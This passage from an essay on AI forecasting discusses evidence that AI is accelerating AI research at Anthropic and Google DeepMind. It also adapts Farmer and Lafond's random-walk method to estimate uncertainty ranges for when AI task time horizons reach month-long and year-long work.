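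A slowdown could easily make a short forecast wrong. If developers halved the growth rate for one year and then returned to the old pace, every later milestone would arrive six months late. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon at the end of that year would be about a third of the forecast value. A forecaster can allow for this by adding the condition "if nobody deliberately slows development", as the AI Futures Project does. The forecast then becomes a projection much like EIA's Reference case, and people will probably ignore its condition just as often.

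Predictions of rapid progress could also speed AI up, by convincing investors to pay for more chips or by convincing companies that they must hurry to keep up with rivals. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 forecast encouraged early orders for nuclear plants in a similar way, to some extent.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best public evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

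METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast in the year since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 or 3 times as fast also plausible. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

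*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but this estimate does not extend to late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

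Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but it leaves the public with the weaker part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the trend had not changed.

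In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

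On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

These statements don't necessarily conflict. AI can do a lot of the work at a company without speeding up progress, for example if new ideas are also getting harder to find. Anthropic may also be ahead of Google, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is between the two companies' results. The difference still matters to forecasters because it's unclear whether one company has sped up or the whole industry has.

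How strong could the feedback become? In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the starting point is that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice as much research. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency has been growing sixfold, efficiency must improve 2.9 times as fast to double the growth of effective compute:

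(2 × (ln 5 + ln 6) − ln 5) / ln 6 = 2.9

If labour and compute for experiments matter equally to efficiency gains, the effective amount of labour has to rise by a factor of 2.9 squared, or about eightfold. Cotra's estimate, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold boost, which is close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

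By the same calculation, doubling the pace again would take roughly another fivefold boost to labour, and more once we account for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That could happen if better models provide each boost quickly enough, but a shortage of compute for experiments would make every boost less effective.

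In AI, success may speed up further growth, and neither population nor energy offers a good recent precedent for that. When energy became scarce in the 1970s, prices rose and people used less, which slowed the growth that had caused the scarcity. Von Foerster's population curve included a feedback similar to AI's, but it began to fail within a decade of the forecast.

### Abilities that don't yet have a trend

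A forecaster can estimate when the world will have 10 billion people by extending the population series until it reaches that number. This method doesn't carry over to transformative AI, because there is no agreed measure of how far AI has transformed society that rises each year towards a known threshold. Experts can even disagree about whether a particular new system is a major advance.

AI forecasters extend a substitute for capability, such as compute, and even an accurate extrapolation can give the wrong date if they misjudge how compute relates to capability. Energy forecasters had a milder version of this problem when they used GDP to predict energy use, since they had decades of data on both.

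Extrapolating from measured capabilities also misses the ones AI does not yet have. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives an example from 2016, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. The table did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which had become central by 2025. Someone extrapolating from AI's abilities in 2016 would have predicted improvements in abilities that turned out to be less central.

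Erdil makes a similar criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu started from the share of tasks exposed to existing kinds of AI, then estimated how many of those would be worth automating and how much that would save. Erdil finds the result reasonable for better language models, but not for whatever AI can do after ten more years.

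Energy forecasters also face this problem. A forecast based on a count of appliances in 1950 would have missed most of the later demand for air conditioning. Population forecasters largely avoid it, because a person in 2050 counts the same as one in 1950.

Erdil agrees that extrapolation is often better for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that a suitable learning algorithm exists. Evolution used fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil treats every power of ten between those amounts and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be enough. If total use grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then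 argues that the true chance is higher because extra computing power could make up for a worse algorithm.

Erdil's alternative to extrapolation avoids anchoring on current AI, but its answer depends mostly on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. Cotra's biological anchors used similar reasoning, and the resulting date moved by ten years within two years. Erdil has identified a real weakness in extrapolation but hasn't shown that the alternative is more accurate.

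### Is any reference class better than none?

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses as a baseline. Defenders of the comparison can argue that population and energy are imperfect reference classes for AI, but that a forecaster without any reference class has only intuition and a theory of how AI works, neither of which has a track record.

Craig and colleagues lend the comparison some support by saying that their recommendations should apply to any field where people must make decisions under extreme uncertainty. But they also warn that general claims about the accuracy of long-range forecasting methods are likely to fail when an unpredictable event changes everything.

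The reply fails when someone applies these error figures directly to AI. UN projections of world population in 2000 were off by an average of 2.8 percent. Putting that margin around GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours gives a range of 39 to 41 hours, which is far too narrow even for a measurement of an existing model. A forecaster with no reference class would probably do better. The expected direction of error can also depend on the class chosen, since most energy forecasts from the 1970s were too high and the IEA's solar projections were far too low.

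The comparison holds much better for forecasters' overconfidence. Shlyakhter found that population and energy forecasters had understated their uncertainty to a similar degree, although one subject is far more predictable than the other. Physicists measuring the mass of the electron had also understated their uncertainty, though by less. The electron meets all four of Hodges and Dewar's conditions, so unstable structure and poor data cannot be the only reasons people state ranges that are too narrow.

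## How wide should the range around an AI forecast be?

The range around an AI forecast should be several times wider than the uncertainty in the fitted trend alone. If the trend held steady from November 2026, AI would reach year-long benchmark tasks in about 25 months. If a forecaster also allows for measurement error, fat tails and a possible change of trend, an 80 percent range runs from about 10 to 77 months. These figures are illustrative and based on stated inputs, and most of the range's width comes from assumptions that nobody can check yet.

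### Turning a growth error into a date error

To forecast a date instead of a level, multiply the number of doublings left by the doubling time:

wait = log₂(threshold / starting level) × doubling time

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. With the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues, AI time horizons would reach a working month in about 14 months, in April 2027. With the older seven-month doubling time, that would take about 27 months, until May 2028.

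An error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same percentage. If the true doubling time is a tenth longer than assumed, the wait is a tenth longer too. An error in the starting level instead shifts the date by a fixed amount:

shift = log₂(error factor) × doubling time

If the estimated starting level is double the true level, the forecast date is one doubling time too early, whether the threshold is a month or a century of work. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away the threshold is, so it matters more than an error in the starting level only when the threshold is distant.

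By November GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. Extrapolating from 12 hours in February gives 68 hours for November with the 3.6-month doubling time and 29 hours with the seven-month one. The actual growth corresponds to a doubling time of 5.2 months, but METR changed its tasks in between, so this is not a clean test of either rate.

An error of a given number of doublings covers much more time when growth is slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, so the level they expected around 2030 seems to have arrived in 2026. Their two predictions imply a doubling time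 of a year or more. An error of three doublings is three years at one doubling a year, but 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

### The starting level and the threshold

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. This table shows the wait from February 2026 to month-long tasks for different starting levels:

| Starting level | Doublings left | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
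|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end of METR's 95% interval) | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 4.5 | 16 months | 32 months |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours (high end of METR's 95% interval) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

The second row comes from METR's check on its calculation. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent. The horizons of most other models change by only 5 to 10 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

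Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks in METR's tests. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which raised its estimate for long tasks. The three-hour drop delays the forecast date by six weeks at the faster growth rate and by three months at the slower one.

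The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates made without a human attempt fall within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the length of the longest tasks, because the highest values in noisy data are usually too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

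The threshold is also uncertain. No task in that set was longer than 30 hours, so a month-long task was more than five times as long as any METR had used. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve does not extend past 30 hours either.

The threshold for a month of work also depends on who does it. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. If an employee who knows the project does in a month what takes a newcomer two, the threshold for a month of that employee's work is 334 hours, which adds one doubling. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent adds about 2.3 more doublings if 80 percent horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50 percent ones.

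### Farmer and Lafond's method

A forecaster also needs to know how fast uncertainty grows with lead time. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked this out for the cost of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, which tend to get cheaper exponentially.

The usual approach fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and treats each year's distance from the line as temporary. After a bad year, the next year's cost is expected to be back on the line. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent:

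this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change in log cost, and the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. A forecaster with data on *m* yearly changes estimates the drift by subtracting the first log cost from the last and dividing by *m*, then forecasts τ years ahead by adding τ times this estimate to the latest log cost.

Two things can then go wrong. First, the future shocks add up. Independent shocks have variances that add, so after τ years this part of the error has a variance of τ*K*². Second, the estimated drift contains the average of *m* past shocks, which has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats this error every year, so it is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so

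variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

With five years of data, the expression in brackets is 1.2 one year ahead, 10 five years ahead and 100 twenty years ahead. The standard deviation after twenty years is therefore ten times *K*, compared with 4.5 times *K* if the forecaster knew the true drift. The two terms are equal when τ equals *m*, so uncertainty about the drift is the larger source of error when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The two terms also correspond to the first two kinds of error in the National Research Council's model for population.

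Because the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same few years, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's *t*, which has fatter tails when there are few data points.

The researchers started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. More than half were chemicals, and the rest included computer hardware, energy technologies and consumer goods. For each technology, they made forecasts from past dates, using the previous five yearly changes in cost to predict up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts in total. Many covered overlapping years and so shared the same shocks. To allow for this, the researchers simulated the whole procedure many times and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

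The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what it gives for independent shocks. The formula fit well once Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year. After scaling the errors this way, they found little sign of tails fatter than those of Student's *t*. Forecasts also improved with more years of data, up to the 16 they tested, as one would expect if the underlying trends were fairly stable.

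This test was probably somewhat easy, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the carry-over to match the same errors they were trying to explain. They also picked the 53 technologies using the full record, including the years being forecast, and someone in 1970 could not have known which costs would keep falling. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose.

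Farmer and Lafond's forecasting method gives wide ranges. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling about 10 percent a year. With 33 years of data, the method gives a central price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030 and a 95 percent interval from about 2 cents to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

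Farmer and Lafond made only a limited comparison between their method and expert forecasts. Individual experts' ranges for the future cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with the method's ranges, but those experts were forecasting the cost of electricity, which depends on more than the cost of solar modules. In another survey, experts' probabilities that modules would cost less than 30 cents by 2030 were broadly similar to the method's. Cost forecasts for nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert judgement and their method side by side.

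### An illustrative range for AI

The method carries over easily to the task time horizon, with doublings in place of log costs. These are the inputs:

- The starting level is 40 hours in November 2026.
- The thresholds are a working month of 167 hours, which is 2.06 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 5.64 doublings away. Both are for 50 percent reliability.
- The growth rates for three years are 1.97, 2.70 and 3.33 doublings a year. The first two are ryan_greenblatt's figures for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. The third treats METR's 3.6-month doubling time as the growth rate for 2026.
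- The drift is their average, 2.67 doublings a year, or one every 4.5 months.
- *K* is their standard deviation, about 0.7 doublings.

AI counts as having reached a threshold if its horizon is above it on a given date. The two ends of an 80 percent range are then the values of τ that satisfy

2.67τ ± *q* × (standard deviation of the error at τ) = doublings left

where *q* is 1.28 for a normal distribution. The plus sign gives the early end and the minus sign the late end. Each row of the table keeps the uncertainty from the rows above it:

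| Uncertainty added | Month-long tasks (months from November 2026) | Year-long tasks (months from November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None: steady growth | 9 | 25 |
| Yearly shocks | 6 to 14 | 20 to 32 |
| Uncertain drift | 6 to 15 | 19 to 35 |
| Shocks that carry over | 5 to 18 | 17 to 41 |
| Starting level and threshold | 3 to 20 | 16 to 42 |
| Fat tails | under 1 to 29 | 12 to 55 |
| Possible change of trend | under 1 to 37 | 10 to 77 |

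The row for carry-over simply doubles the variance, since Farmer and Lafond's squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would give.

I base the uncertainty in the starting level on the width of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. METR's newer tasks may have narrowed this for GPT-6 Astra. For the threshold, I guess a standard deviation of half a doubling. Together, these two uncertainties widen the range for month-long tasks by about five months and the range for year-long tasks by about three months, because errors in the level matter less for a distant threshold.

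Allowing for fat tails raises *q* from 1.28 to 1.89, the value for Student's *t* distribution when *K* comes from three yearly figures. The early end of the range for month-long tasks is then less than a month away. The measurement is uncertain enough that there is roughly a 9 percent chance the best model is already past the threshold, so the early date does not mean that AI is about to improve by a factor of four in a few weeks.

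The last row assigns a 20 percent chance that growth halves from now on, a 20 percent chance that it doubles and a 60 percent chance that it stays at the average. METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic is a reason to take further acceleration seriously. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of that result could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The limits on spending and training run length are reasons to include a slowdown.

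But these probabilities are judgements, and the data on time horizons are little help in setting them. METR explains that when you fit an S-shaped curve to only its early part, small changes in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

The late end of the range moves much further than the early end. If growth doubles, the wait for year-long tasks falls from 25 months to about 13, while if growth halves, the wait rises to 51. The median stays at about 9 months for month-long tasks and 25 for year-long ones, so a forecaster who reports only the median would give nearly the same answer at the top and the bottom of the table.

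Planners who find a range of 10 to 77 months too wide can use the same distribution to estimate the probability that AI will reach a threshold by a particular date. In the illustration, AI has about a 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold for year-long benchmark tasks by the end of 2027 and about an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Someone deciding whether to prepare for such systems by 2028 can use the 20 percent figure without knowing exactly when they will arrive.

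### Is there enough evidence to set a range?

One valid objection is that AI has too few independent past errors to calibrate a range. Suppose a forecaster's 80 percent intervals contain only 60 percent of outcomes. An ordinary statistical test would need about 30 independent outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Since 2021, perhaps four separate developments have each made many AI forecasts wrong at once. At that rate, collecting 30 would take more than 35 years. Forecasting many different quantities would help somewhat if their errors were not closely correlated.

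Farmer and Lafond faced a similar shortage, since many of their series had only 15 or 20 data points. They solved it by pooling 53 technologies and assuming that all of them follow the same kind of random process. It is much less certain that AI follows that process too, because a time horizon depends on which tasks METR uses. A unit cost means roughly the same thing from year to year, although Farmer and Lafond concede that televisions, for example, improved greatly in quality.

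The other objection is that borrowing error sizes from other fields is arbitrary. The illustration mostly avoids this by taking *K* from AI's own growth rates, but it uses only three rates, and they rise steadily. Someone who believes AI progress is accelerating would say *K* measures that acceleration rather than random shocks, and that the central forecast grows too slowly.

Borrowing *K* from other technologies would also make a large difference. Across the 53 technologies, faster improvement came with larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship in two ways, which give a *K* of about 1.1 and 2.1 doublings at AI's growth rate, compared with 0.7 from the AI record. But the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved less than half as fast as the time horizon has, so both figures are extrapolations.

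With a *K* of 1.1, the fat-tailed range for year-long tasks would be about 10 to 100 months instead of 12 to 55. With a *K* of 2.1, the range would have no upper limit, because the formula would give about a one in eight chance that AI never permanently reaches the threshold.

The objection is right about the exact width, since 77 months is not a measured quantity. But leaving out a source of error because its size is unknown amounts to assuming it is zero, and the record of other fields gives good reason to reject that assumption. The way errors grow with lead time also seems safer to borrow from those fields than the size of the errors, because it follows from simple arithmetic and held up across very different technologies. A sensible forecaster would publish the range for several values of *K* so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

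### Practices that population and energy agencies adopted late

AI forecasters can't quickly collect decades of outcomes, but they can make sure today's forecasts will be useful as evidence. Population and energy agencies were slow to do this. EIA had published outlooks for about four decades before it released the standard deviations of its errors in 2022, and the UN had published projections for decades before it attached probabilities to them.

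The easiest step is to archive every forecast with its date, its full range, an exact definition of the target and the measurement that will settle the question. METR has revised its figure for Opus 4.6, for example, so whether a forecast looks right can depend on which version of the data a scorer uses. The outcome may also not be measured at all. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A forecaster could name a second measure in advance for such cases.

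Scoring should cover the ranges as well as the medians. It should happen on fixed dates, whatever the result, so that the record doesn't consist mostly of forecasts that surprised people.

Forecasters should also report errors in the starting level and the growth rate separately, because the two can offset each other, as EIA's errors in GDP and energy intensity did. For example, a trend of doubling every seven months from 12 hours in February predicted 29 hours for November. If the November measurement is right, the forecast was too low by 0.45 doublings, which looks fairly good. But if the private-task figure of 7.2 hours was the better starting level, the forecast began 0.74 doublings too high and then underestimated growth by 1.19 doublings, far more than the total error would suggest.

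Finally, every elaborate forecast should have to beat a simple extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond offer their random walk as a benchmark, and demographers' forecasts were little better than constant growth rates at lead times of five or ten years. Someone has to set the simple rule in advance, because the choice of period matters so much for AI. Cotra's January median has so far been more accurate than a seven-month doubling time and less accurate than a four-month one. METR published its four-month estimate two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so calling it the obvious benchmark now relies on hindsight.
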